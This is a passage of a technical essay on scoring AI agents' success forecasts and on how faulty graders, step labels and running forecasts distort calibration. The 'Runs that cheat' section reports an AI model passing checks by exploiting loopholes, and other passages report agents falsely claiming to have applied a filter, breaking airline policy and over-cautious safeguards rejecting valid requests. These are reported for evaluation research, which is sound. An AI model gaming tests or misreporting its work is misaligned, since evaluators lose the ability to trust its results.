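A cautious agent might complete all four subgoals in 60% of its runs and, in the rest, change nothing and earn no milestone points. This agent is clearly better for the customer than the original one, but with equal weights it scores 0.60 and the original scores 0.875. If the new booking has a weight of 0.7 and the other subgoals 0.1 each, the original agent's score falls to 0.65, which is still above the cautious agent's 0.60. The cautious agent scores higher only when the new booking has a weight above 0.8.

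Even then, the scores don't show how bad the original agent is. Its average value is −1.5 per run, compared with +0.6 for the cautious agent, and no set of positive weights can produce a negative score. Allowing negative points doesn't solve the problem. Cancelling the old ticket without booking a new one is worth −4. Booking without cancelling leaves the customer with two tickets, which might be worth −1. Adding these gives −5, but doing both is worth +1. The value of one milestone depends on whether the agent reaches the other, so the evaluator has to value the final state as a whole.

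A forecast of the weighted fraction therefore shouldn't determine whether the agent may act unless the weights closely match value in the cases that matter.

### Damage on the way

The earlier threshold of 0.8 for acting on a forecast assumed that every failure does the same harm. Separating harmless failures from harmful ones changes the rule. If s is the probability of success and h the probability of a harmful failure, with benefit g and loss l as before, then acting has positive expected value when

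s · g > h · l

The cautious agent has s = 0.6 and h = 0, so the airline should let it act, even though 0.6 is well below the old threshold. The forecaster can state s and h separately, and an evaluator can give each a Brier score. This requires labels for both success and harm.

Some datasets label side effects separately from success. For *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents and gave separate answers about success, possible side effects of unnecessary actions, and repetitive loops. If an agent buys the right product and several irrelevant ones, its run can count as successful and still be flagged for side effects.

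Producing harm labels automatically is difficult. Lù and colleagues tested LLM judges, language models that read the record of a run and give a verdict. When a judge built on GPT-4o mini flagged side effects, it was right about 7% of the time. More recent judges do well on narrow checks. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares three judges with human majority votes on 200 cases from coding agents. The judges agreed strongly with the human votes on file reading, environment integrity and excessive resource use. They agreed less on whether the agent had followed its instructions, because checking this requires tracking every action through a long log.

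Checking only the final state can miss violations too. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a finding by Rabinovich and colleagues that, on τ²-bench's airline tasks, between 8% and 17% of the calls that changed data broke the airline's policy even though the final database matched the answer key.

### What a faulty grader does to the scores

Suppose now that everyone agrees on a definition of success but the grader sometimes applies it wrongly. Let q be the true success rate, a the share of successes that the grader marks wrong, and b the share of failures that it marks right. The observed success rate is

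r = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

With q = 0.8, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the observed rate is 0.64 + 0.02 = 0.66. A perfect forecaster's forecasts average 0.8, so it looks overconfident by 14 percentage points.

The size and direction of the distortion depend on the forecast. The grader passes 80% of runs with a true success probability of 1 and 10% of runs with a probability of 0, so the perfect forecaster's calibration curve is too flat. The forecaster looks overconfident for forecasts above b / (a + b), which is one third here, and underconfident for forecasts below it.

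Recalibration makes this worse. If a developer fits a curve from forecasts to faulty labels, the curve will reflect the grader's mistakes as well as the agent's chances of success. It would lower a correct forecast of 0.8 to 0.66. The developer would then report excellent calibration for forecasts that are 14 percentage points too low on the real task.

Ranking suffers as well. In this example, 3% of the runs labelled as successes are really failures, and 47% of the runs labelled as failures are really successes. If the grader's mistakes don't depend on the forecast once the true outcome is known, then

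observed AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 0.03 − 0.47)(true AUROC − 0.5)

The measured AUROC is half as far from 0.5, the value for random guessing, as the true AUROC. A forecaster with a true AUROC of 0.90 scores 0.70, and one that ranks perfectly scores 0.75.

An evaluator who knows a and b can recover the true success rate from q = (r − b) / (1 − a − b). To estimate a and b, people must recheck random samples of both the passed and the failed runs. The correction also assumes that the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the forecast, which may not hold when a language model does the grading. Lù and colleagues found that judges readily accept an agent's reasoning even when it is wrong. In one case, an agent wrote that it had applied a search filter when no filter was in place, and the judge passed the run. If the agent's confidence estimate rests on the same false belief, the forecast and the label will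 both be wrong, so the forecast will look accurate.

### How often graders are wrong

Scripted rules and LLM judges tend to err in opposite directions. On web tasks, Lù and colleagues found that the benchmarks' own rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. One rule required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it. LLM judges passed more of the successful runs, but experts considered at least 30% of the runs that each judge passed to be failures. In one such run, the user asked the agent to buy cereal, but the agent only put it in the cart.

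The table shows success rates on WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites. The last two columns give the signed gap for a forecaster whose average forecast equals the experts' success rate.

| Agent's model | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o judge | Gap under rules | Gap under judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% | +24.3 points | −9.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% | +16.7 points | −7.7 points |
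| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% | +3.8 points | −19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% | +4.0 points | −5.2 points |

The same forecasts would look overconfident under the rules and underconfident under the judge. The error also varies between agents, so one fixed correction wouldn't make them comparable. Under the rules, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's forecasts would look much worse calibrated than Qwen2.5-VL's, even if both were perfectly calibrated.

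Grading rules have remained a problem in newer work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people rechecked all the disagreements and a sample of the rest. Of the 150 verdicts, 15.3% were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had succeeded but was graded as failing. Another 4.7% of the runs were misjudged because the task was broken, such as one that asked for the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery data.

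These percentages are shares of recorded failures, so they don't translate directly into a or b. If an agent has a recorded success rate of 40% and 10.7% of its recorded failures are really successes, its true rate is about 46%, assuming all the recorded successes are correct. Dong and colleagues didn't audit successes, so they couldn't test that assumption. Broken tasks are a separate problem. A forecast near 0 is correct for an impossible task, but noticing a fault in the benchmark doesn't show that the forecaster can judge its own work.

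Im's study covers errors in both directions. Im scored 2,160 runs on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks with the benchmark's checks and with a judge built on GPT-4.1 mini. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of runs. It passed about 96% of runs, while the benchmark passed 53%. Two people also labelled 120 of the runs, and Im weighted their labels to represent the full set.

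| Grader | Successes marked wrong, share of all runs | Failures marked right, share of all runs | Gap for a perfect forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench's own checks | 11.2% | 7.0% | +4 points |
| LLM judge | 1.8% | 39.9% | −38 points |

The weighted human success rate was about 57%, which gives the gaps in the last column. The benchmark's label errors partly cancel in the average, but they still distort measurements of ranking quality. If label errors were unrelated to the forecasts, a perfect ranking would have an AUROC of about 0.82 against the benchmark's labels and 0.61 against the judge's. These figures are rough and come from 120 labelled runs, but they suggest that label errors may partly explain some of the low AUROCs that Oh and colleagues measured on τ²-bench, although they used partly different tasks.

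The judge's stability could easily mislead an evaluator, because repeating the verdict reveals random errors but not a consistent tendency to pass bad runs. In 11 of the human-labelled runs, the agent changed the database when it should have left it alone, for example by cancelling a reservation that the policy protected. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy document. The strongest judge that Im tested passed six of them without the document. With it, that judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs.

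Other studies report much better judges. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of personalised phone agents, an LLM judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of rubric criteria. But agreement on single criteria overstates how well a judge can label whole runs. On 120 desktop software tasks in *OpenComputer* (2026), the judge agreed with people on 92.2% of checklist items but on only 95 task verdicts, or 79%. A program that read the exact state of the application agreed with them on 97.3% of items and 113 task verdicts.

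Small grading errors add up under the strict definition of success. If a task has five requirements and the grader judges each correctly 92.2% of the time, with independent errors, only 67% of perfect runs will get a perfect grade. The average fraction of points is less sensitive, since one mistake changes the score by a fifth of the total instead of turning a success into a failure. Grading noise is therefore a reason to score the expected fraction, provided the fraction is meaningful to the user.

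Human labels also contain errors. In AgentRewardBench, a second annotator agreed with the first on 89.3% of the runs they both labelled. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert later checked 30 runs sampled from its high-quality successes and rejected eight. In one rejected run, the task asked for an item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a mobile screenshot. In Im's study, the annotators agreed fairly well on whether the agent had handled the task correctly (Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.69). They agreed less on whether it had complied with the policy (κ was 0.31), even after meeting to align their criteria.

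### Runs that cheat

A label can be disputed even when the grader works exactly as written. For example, an agent may pass a programming task's checks by exploiting a loophole in them. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to measure its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. METR encountered this problem on a large scale, detecting more cheating than by any other public model it had tested with the same simple harness.

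METR normally counts cheating runs as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. Discarding the cheating runs removed data from some of the most informative tasks, so it was not a neutral choice either.

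The same choice affects confidence estimates. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, 50 succeed honestly, 20 pass by cheating and 30 fail. A forecaster gives every run a 0.5 chance of success.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 50% | 0 |
| Count as successes | 70% | −20 points |
| Discard | 62.5% | −12.5 points |

Counting cheating as failure is usually right for a customer who wants working software, but the label then depends on how well the evaluator detects cheating, as METR acknowledges for its own measurement. If the evaluator catches only 15 of the 20 cheating runs, the recorded success rate is 55%.

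The agent also needs to know what counts as success. If it has found a loophole and reports a 0.95 chance of passing the tests, that number may be accurate for the test result but far too high for honest success. An evaluator should therefore ask for the probability of completing the task within the rules. It should also store the test result and the cheating verdict as separate labels, so others can rescore the forecasts if they disagree about what counts as cheating.

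### Requests that need a question or a refusal

People rarely specify a task completely, and Oh and colleagues argue that tasks for agents are too complex to specify all at once. Suppose the customer asks only for "a flight on Thursday" and two flights have free seats, but the answer key accepts only the earlier one. An agent that picks at random and books without error has a 0.5 chance of matching the key. If the customer would have been happy with either flight, the real chance of success is close to 1 and the key is wrong. If she needed the earlier one, 0.5 is the right forecast and the agent should have asked her which flight to book.

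A run in which the agent asks a question is easy to grade if somebody answers. τ²-bench has a simulated customer, so the agent can ask, continue and get an ordinary outcome label. In a benchmark without a user, the run ends at the question. Counting all such runs as failures penalises agents for asking when the instructions are ambiguous, but counting them all as successes lets an agent get a perfect score by asking a question on every task. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether the agent could have found the answer in its instructions or with its tools.

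That decision is hard to check. *iPrefBench* uses a judge to grade the information that phone agents request from users, but it doesn't compare the judge with people on each piece of information, because the judge and people may divide the same exchange differently. The high agreement on its rubric criteria therefore doesn't show that the judge can distinguish necessary questions from unnecessary ones.

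Refusals are easier to grade, since a correct refusal often leaves a state that a program can check. Besides the two graders above, Im used a simple rule that compares whether a task called for a database change with whether the agent made one. It caught all 11 forbidden changes. But the rule doesn't check what the agent changed, so it would pass a rebooking onto the wrong flight.

An agent's forecast can be scored wrongly if the agent and the benchmark use different definitions of success. Suppose a customer asks for a cancellation that the policy forbids, and the agent correctly foresees that it will refuse. If the agent takes "success" to mean that the customer gets what she asked for, it will report a success probability of 0. The benchmark will label the refusal 1, for success, and the agent will receive the worst possible Brier score even though it predicted the run correctly. The prompt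 has to state that a proper refusal counts as success.

Stopping a run can be a mistake even when it looks careful. Im also tested safeguards that checked the evidence before each database change and could end a run by handing it to a person. In the runs Im traced, the summary given to the checker left out facts such as the order's status and whether the customer had proved her identity, so the checker rejected valid requests. Labelling every handover as a success would have hidden that fault. When a record ends with a justified question or handover and nobody knows what happened next, the evaluator should treat the outcome as missing instead of filling in a 0 or a 1.

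## Correct steps versus a successful task

An outcome label covers a whole run, but an agent can also state how confident it is in a single step. Let Yₜ be 1 if step t is correct and 0 if it isn't. Step confidence is an estimate of Pr(Yₜ = 1), based on the history before the step and the action the agent has just chosen. The task forecast after the same step is an estimate of Pr(Y = 1 | hₜ), the chance that the whole run will succeed.

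An agent's confidence in its current step can differ widely from its confidence in the whole task. An airline agent looking up a booking by customer number can be 99% sure of that step but give the rebooking only a 60% chance of success, because Thursday's flights might be full. Later, it may doubt its latest search but still expect to complete the rebooking, because it has plenty of steps left to repeat the search.

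### What each number is for

Step scores help developers find faults. If the booking agent fails on 40% of its runs, the outcomes alone don't show whether it misreads the fare rules or cancels tickets too early. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *AgentProcessBench* that tool calls often have irreversible effects, so it matters to catch a bad step when it happens. Step labels also give more data per run. Their annotators labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs. The gain is smaller than these totals suggest, because steps in the same run belong to the same task and are often affected by the same mistake.

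Some evidence suggests that the extra detail from judging each step is useful. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites studies in mathematics in which verifiers (models that check solutions) were better when trained on feedback for each step than on feedback for final answers. For agent runs, Fan and colleagues found that judgements of steps provided information beyond judgements of outcomes when choosing the best of several attempts.

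The decision to let an agent continue depends on the forecast for the whole task, because a run can fail after a correct step or recover from a mistaken search. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), a model called Precog-RM predicts the final outcome of an unfinished run and uses the prediction to decide whether the run should continue. If the run stops, the predicted outcome replaces the real one as the training reward. A judgment of the latest step couldn't replace the real outcome in this way. Hathidara makes a similar point about training confidence, that rewarding an agent for judging its current step well does not ensure that it can predict the outcome. With outcome labels, the evaluator also doesn't have to judge individual steps on tasks with many valid paths.

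### Rules for labelling a step

A step can be "correct" under at least three definitions: it met its local goal, it brought the task nearer to completion, or it left success possible. The table applies these definitions to three steps from different runs of the airline task, measuring nearness to completion by the number of subgoals remaining.

| Step | Met its local goal | Fewer subgoals left | Success still possible |
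|---|---|---|---|
| Searches Wednesday's flights by mistake | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Searches Thursday's flights, as asked | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cancels the old ticket, but the customer needs the refund to pay for the new one and it takes five days | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each rule gives a different set of results for the three steps. The second rule's results also depend on how the evaluator measures distance from the goal, since the Thursday search is useful but completes no subgoal. Under a looser version of that rule, a step passes if it doesn't take the agent further from the goal, so all three steps pass.

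The local rule is the easiest to apply from a transcript until the agent makes its first mistake. Suppose the agent misreads the fare class and then correctly follows the rules for the wrong class. It's unclear whether the second step is right. Work on mathematical reasoning usually avoids the question. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) labels only the position of the first wrong step, because correctness becomes ambiguous afterwards. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels each partial solution as a whole, so every partial solution that includes an error counts as wrong. This suits a proof, where later lines build on the error, but if an agent searched for the wrong date and then fixed the mistake, everything after the search would still count as wrong.

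As a compromise for agents, Fan and colleagues had annotators give +1 to a step that was correct and useful, −1 to one that was wrong or harmful, and 0 to a reasonable step with little effect, such as opening a valid web address that returned an error. After a mistake, every step that depended on it also got −1 until the agent explicitly corrected the mistake or moved on to an unrelated subtask. Two people labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of steps (Cohen's κ = 0.767). They could see labels suggested by three language models, which may have raised their agreement. However, the final labels matched each model's labels only 67–72% of the time, so the annotators were not simply copying them.

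The table gives some of the results, as percentages of all steps (including neutral ones) in the failed or successful runs:

| Task set | Correct steps in failed runs | Wrong steps in failed runs | Wrong steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 64.6% | 14.0% |
| GAIA | 27.1% | 62.6% | 12.4% |
| BFCL | 64.3% | 31.9% | 3.8% |
| τ²-bench | 47.3% | 48.0% | 8.0% |

Step correctness and task success are related, but neither determines the other. On BFCL, almost two thirds of the steps in failed runs were correct. On τ²-bench, successful runs averaged 12.6 steps, of which 8.0%, or about one per run, were wrong.

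Fan and colleagues conclude from the failed runs that agents fail through accumulated mistakes rather than a single wrong action. Their labelling rule makes this hard to tell, because one early mistake can cause ten dependent steps to be labelled −1. They also found that Qwen3-4B, the smallest model they tested, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps. On hard tasks it tended to stop early, before a mistake could affect later steps. Averaging over steps would therefore give too high a score to an agent that gives up.

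Another option is to construct runs with correct labels known in advance, as *trajectory-judge* does to test language models that judge agents. Any alarm on a run built without mistakes is then certainly false. But constructed runs may not contain the mistakes that agents make on their own.

The third rule, under which a step is correct if success remains possible, has a convenient mathematical property. Once success has become impossible, every later label is 0, and the label of the last step equals the outcome. The outcome is therefore exactly the product of the step labels:

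Y = Y₁ · Y₂ · … · Y_T

Lin and colleagues call this the survival convention and point out that nobody can observe the label when the step happens. In the table, the agent cancels the right ticket with the customer's agreement, but whether the step should get a 0 depends on how she intends to pay. More generally, an evaluator has to know whether any successful continuation exists, which is close to the forecasting problem that the labels were supposed to help with. The rule is also very lenient, since a step that cuts the chance of success from 90% to 1% still gets a 1.

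### Labels from reruns

Rerunning the agent from a given step and counting successes, as Math-Shepherd does, gives a finer answer because it estimates how likely success still is. If eight of ten reruns succeed from just before the cancellation but only one of ten from just after it, the cancellation was probably a bad step, even if it looked reasonable. With ten reruns from each point, the standard error of the difference can be as high as 0.22, so the comparison can detect only large effects.

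An evaluator can compare the share of successful reruns directly with the task forecast, but that share can be a misleading label for the step itself. If the agent mistakenly searches for Wednesday, but in all ten reruns it notices the error, searches again and completes the task, the wrong search gets a perfect score.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats such scores in mathematical reasoning as false positives. It uses a language model to check each rerun for later steps that revise the earlier one. If there are any, the rerun counts as a failure for the earlier step, even though the final answer is right. This makes sense for judging whether the step was correct, but it would make the score unsuitable as a target for the task forecast, because the agent's ability to recover is part of its chance of success.

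A model that scores steps is called a "process reward model", but *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* notes that the term sometimes means a model of step correctness and sometimes a model of eventual success. One model of each kind can give the same step very different scores even when both are well calibrated.

### Why step probabilities don't simply multiply

One simple way to forecast whether a task will succeed is to multiply the calibrated confidences of its steps. Twenty steps at 0.95 each would give 0.36. Oh and colleagues trace this approach to work that scored mathematical solutions by either the product of the step probabilities or the smallest one.

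Lin and colleagues show with an example that the product of the step confidences can be wrong even when each confidence is perfectly calibrated. An agent must succeed at two steps, which both depend on the same toss of a fair coin. In one version, both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 is calibrated for each. The product is 1/4, but the agent's true chance of success is 1/2 because it succeeds whenever the coin lands heads. In another version, the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails. The confidences are still calibrated and the product is still 1/4, but the agent can never succeed because one step always fails.

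The missing information is how the steps depend on each other. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each step is correct, and ρ is the correlation between Y₁ and Y₂, then

Pr(Y₁ = 1 and Y₂ = 1) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With p₁ = p₂ = 1/2, the second term is ρ/4, so the formula gives 1/2 for ρ = 1 and 0 for ρ = −1, as in the two coin examples.

Multiplying the steps' chances of being correct gives only a small error for two reliable steps. If each has a 0.9 chance of being correct, the product is 0.81, and the true chance that both are correct must lie between 0.8 and 0.9. For twenty such steps, the product is 0.12, but the true chance that all are correct could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9. The correlations between pairs of steps are no longer enough to determine it.

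An exact product does exist for longer runs. Let qₖ be the chance that step k is correct given that all earlier steps were correct. The chance R that every step is correct is

R = q₁ · q₂ · … · q_T

The ordinary product uses pₖ, the overall chance that step k is correct, in place of qₖ. Lin and colleagues show that the difference is

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ · √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) · √((1 − Rₖ₋₁) / Rₖ₋₁)

Let pₖ be the chance that step k is correct, and Rₖ₋₁ the chance that the first k − 1 steps are all correct. The coupling coefficient ρₖ is the correlation between these two events. If ρₖ is positive, step k is more likely to be correct in runs with no earlier errors than in runs overall. With pₖ = 0.9 and ρₖ = 0.1, the difference is 0.03 when half of the runs have been free of errors so far, and 0.09 when only a tenth have. The same weak correlation therefore has a larger effect on this probability late in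 a long run. When the coupling is positive, multiplying the pₖ values underestimates the chance that every step is correct.

Survival labels only partly remove the problem, although Lin and colleagues say they remove it. They settle the second coin example, where success is impossible from the start, because a confidence of 1/2 in the first step is no longer calibrated. In the first example, however, both survival labels are 1 on heads and 0 on tails, so two calibrated confidences of 1/2 still multiply to 1/4. The product is right only if the second confidence is the chance of survival given that the run has survived so far, which is 1.

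Multiplying local step probabilities assumes that a run succeeds exactly when every step is correct. This fails when an agent recovers from a mistake. If an airline agent searches for Wednesday flights by mistake, notices the error and books the right flight, the search is labeled 0 and the outcome 1. For an agent that can recover like this, even the exact product gives only the chance of a run with no incorrect steps, which may be well below its chance of success. The product can also be too high, because an agent may take only acceptable steps and still run out of time.

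Multiplying step confidences also compounds the overconfidence in each step, which can distort the forecast more than dependence between steps does. Lin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chains of four unrelated questions and counted a chain as successful if all four answers were right. On 150 chains of mathematics problems, each answered in a single context, the multiplied confidences averaged 0.84, but only 42% of chains succeeded. The product of the actual accuracies was 0.37. Overconfidence in the steps therefore raised the forecast by 0.47, while dependence between steps raised the success rate by only 0.05. A logistic regression on simple summaries of the four confidences, such as their mean and minimum, cut the ECE of the chain forecast from 0.42 to 0.15 without modelling dependence.

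Adding up uncertainties instead of multiplying probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Oh and colleagues define the uncertainty of a run so that, when entropy is the measure, it equals the sum of the uncertainty in the initial request, each action and each observation. Lin and colleagues object that this total measures how unpredictable a run is, not how likely it is to fail. If the airline agent sometimes checks the fare rules first and sometimes the flights, its actions are hard to predict but harmless. Predictable actions can also be wrong every time, and measures of agreement between runs have the same weakness.

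### Measuring the link between steps in ALFWorld

The four questions in each chain were independent by design, so they provide little evidence about agents whose later steps build on earlier ones. For a more realistic test, Lin and colleagues used ALFWorld. At each step, the agent read a description of its surroundings, chose an action such as opening a drawer, and read the result. It also stated its confidence in the current action and its chance of completing the task. The harness stopped every run after 50 steps.

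Qwen3.5-9B completed 512 runs on 134 different games, or about 3.8 runs per game. Its runs averaged 33.5 steps, and 51.4% succeeded. Llama-3.1-8B's runs averaged 38.3 steps, and 31.7% succeeded. Its results cover only 416 of the 512 scheduled runs. The software discarded a whole batch of 32 runs whenever one labelling call took more than two minutes, which happened three times. This may have removed some states that were hard to label.

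The labels came from an expert planner built into ALFWorld, which works out the remaining steps to the goal from the current state. By default, a step counted as correct if it didn't make the remaining plan longer. Lin and colleagues also tried two other rules: one required the environment to accept the action, and the other required the plan to get shorter.

For each rule, the researchers measured how strongly errors at a step correlated with errors at all the steps before it. Errors could be correlated without one causing another, because runs on hard games tend to have errors throughout. They therefore compared repeated runs of the same game. The table shows the coefficients, with 95% intervals computed by resampling whole games.

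| A step is correct if … | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| the remaining plan gets no longer | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
| the environment accepts the action | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
| the remaining plan gets shorter | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

For Qwen, the coupling between errors is eleven times as strong under the strictest labelling rule as under the default. The default rule detects little coupling because almost every step passes it. For example, an agent can wander around a kitchen for 50 steps without making the plan longer. Any reported measure of coupling therefore needs to include the labelling rule used.

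Even a weak coupling between steps adds up over many steps. For Qwen under the default rule, the product of the step accuracies through step 20 was 0.490, while the share of runs with no wrong step so far was 0.622. Through step 50, the product was 0.139 and the share was 0.274. The product was too low both times, as the theory predicts when the coupling is positive. These shares count runs with only acceptable steps so far, not runs that completed the task.

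Only part of the difference of 0.132 at step 20 comes from one error leading to another. Lin and colleagues found a coupling under the default rule of 0.079 when they pooled all games, compared with 0.035 within games. Differences in difficulty between games probably explain much of the rest. The cause doesn't matter for predicting how often the product will be wrong, but it does matter for deciding whether to fix early errors or set easier tasks.

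The same runs show that an agent can be underconfident about its steps and overconfident about the task. Over the last ten steps, Qwen's step confidence was 31 percentage points too low on average, while its task forecast was 42 points too high. Llama's step confidence was 13 points too low and its task forecast 83 points too high. A developer who checked only the step confidences would have concluded that these agents were too cautious.

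Step confidence may look too low partly because the step label is lenient. If nearly every step counts as correct, an agent has to report nearly 100% to look calibrated. But an agent that takes the question about its current action to mean "Is this a useful action?" could sensibly report 65%. Counting a step as correct only if it shortens the plan could shrink the gap or even reverse it. The task forecasts are overconfident under every step rule, because the rule doesn't change the outcome label.

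### What follows a first error

Exact step labels also make it possible to find the first error in each run and see what happened next.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 201 of 512 | 258 of 416 |
| Average position of the first error in the run | 35% of the way through | 20% of the way through |
| Average confidence in the action at that step | 0.856 | 0.844 |
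| Remaining plan later returns to its earlier length | 60% | 63% |
| Run succeeds | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| Run succeeds, if the first error came early | 2.9% | 5.6% |

Step confidence gave no warning of these errors. For Qwen, it was even higher at the first error than its average over the first ten steps of all runs. That average was at most 0.775, because it was 22.5 points below the share of correct steps, which can't exceed 100%. This weakens the main argument for asking an agent about each step, at least for these two models, because their confidence did not locate the errors that the step labels did.

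Most agents that made an error later undid the damage, in the sense that the remaining plan became as short as before, but very few of them went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the repair used up steps and left too few to finish the task. That may be true of some runs, but it's doubtful as a general explanation. In a Qwen run that uses its whole budget, a first error 35% of the way through comes at about step 18. This leaves 32 steps, nearly as many as an average run takes in total.

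Other explanations fit at least as well. Hard games produce both more errors and more failures, and failed runs tend to last longer, which gives the agent more chances to make an error. By subtraction, about 78% of the 311 Qwen runs without an error succeeded, compared with 10% of the runs with one, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the error from the difficulty of the game. About 68 of the runs without an error still failed.

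The especially low success rate after early errors needs similar care, because Lin and colleagues report an error's position relative to the final length of the run. An error at step 15 is late in a run that succeeds at step 20 but early in one that fails at step 50. Successes therefore tend to fall into the "late" group even if the timing of the error makes no difference. The late-error groups also had only 18 runs for Qwen and 11 for Llama.

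ALFWorld is a simulation, so an evaluator could replay a run to just before its first error, let the agent finish from there several times, and then do the same from just after the error. The difference between the two success rates would show how much the error itself reduced the agent's chance of success on that game.

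## Scoring a forecast that is updated at every step

At every step, a running forecast should match the agent's real chance of eventual success, written here as

qₜ = Pr(Y = 1 | hₜ)

A perfect running forecast has cₜ = qₜ at every step. A running forecast is hard to score because qₜ changes during the run and the evaluator never observes it, seeing only the stated forecasts and one outcome.

### The probability being forecast

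The value of qₜ depends on the agent, the harness and the mix of tasks, so an evaluator has to hold all three fixed. Suppose the airline agent has just found two flights on Thursday. Given the same transcript so far, it is less likely to complete the rebooking if the harness allows two more steps instead of twenty, or if customers in the benchmark often change their minds.

During a run, qₜ can rise, as when the search finds free seats, or fall, as when the fare rules forbid a change. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) instead considers the probability that the run so far contains no critical error. It approximates this probability by multiplying the step confidences or taking the lowest one, so the estimate can never rise. The estimate is therefore unsuitable as a forecast of success, because an agent's chance of success can rise when it recovers from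 a mistake. Even the probability that the run so far contains no critical error can rise, for example when the database confirms a booking number that the agent was unsure about.

Although qₜ moves, its expected change at every step is zero:

E[qₜ₊₁ | hₜ] = qₜ

An ideal forecast is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next step equals its current value. If a forecaster at 0.6 expected to be at 0.7 after the next step, it would already have reason to say 0.7. Rises and falls need not be equally likely. Suppose the forecast is 0.6 and the agent is about to check the fare rules. With probability 0.9 the check finds no obstacle and the forecast rises to 0.65, and with probability 0.1 it finds one and the forecast drops to 0.15. The expected value is 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.6, so an ideal forecast can rise slightly on most runs and fall sharply on a few.

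The rule applies to all runs that share a history, whatever happens to them later. If an evaluator plots only the successful runs, even an ideal forecast will drift upwards. Finished runs also have to stay in the average, with each run's outcome as its final value.

### A test based on how much the forecast moves

The martingale property leads to a test that doesn't require knowing qₜ. An ideal forecast might start at 0.5, move to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, and then move to 1 if the run succeeds or 0 if it fails. The first change is 0.3 in either direction, so its square is 0.09. From 0.8, the forecast rises by 0.2 with probability 0.8 or falls by 0.8 with probability 0.2, so the expected square of the second change is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. By symmetry, it is the same from 0.2. The expected total is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, which equals 0.5 × (1 − 0.5).

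The same result holds for every ideal forecast. If it starts at p, the expected sum of its squared changes, including the last one to the outcome, is p(1 − p). The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, call the sum of squared changes "movement" and the quantity p(1 − p) "uncertainty". They show that expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty between any two points in time. The proof uses an identity for a change from c to c′:

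(c′ − c)² − [c(1 − c) − c′(1 − c′)] = (2c − 1)(c − c′)

The left side is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. For an ideal forecast, the expected value of c′ is c, so the right side has an expected value of zero.

For an ideal forecast, the expected squared change from an update equals the expected improvement in the Brier score. In the example, the expected Brier score falls from 0.25 for the first forecast to 0.16 for the second, and the difference of 0.09 equals the expected squared change between them.

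To run the test, an evaluator adds up the squared changes in each run, subtracts c₁(1 − c₁), and checks whether the average over many runs differs from zero. The runs may come from different tasks and start from different forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin advise against the usual normal approximation unless the total movement in the data is at least 3. Reaching that total takes about 12 runs for ideal forecasts that start at 0.5, and about 63 for those that start at 0.95, where the expected movement is 0.0475 per run.

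Movement is too high for the identity to hold when forecasts tend to return towards 0.5. In Augenblick and Rabin's model, this happens when people overreact to new evidence or give too little weight to what they already knew. Movement is too low when people underreact or cling to their first impression. In data on more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, movement was 20% higher than it should have been. Forecasts from a program that predicted baseball games moved slightly too little. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came close to satisfying the identity once Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

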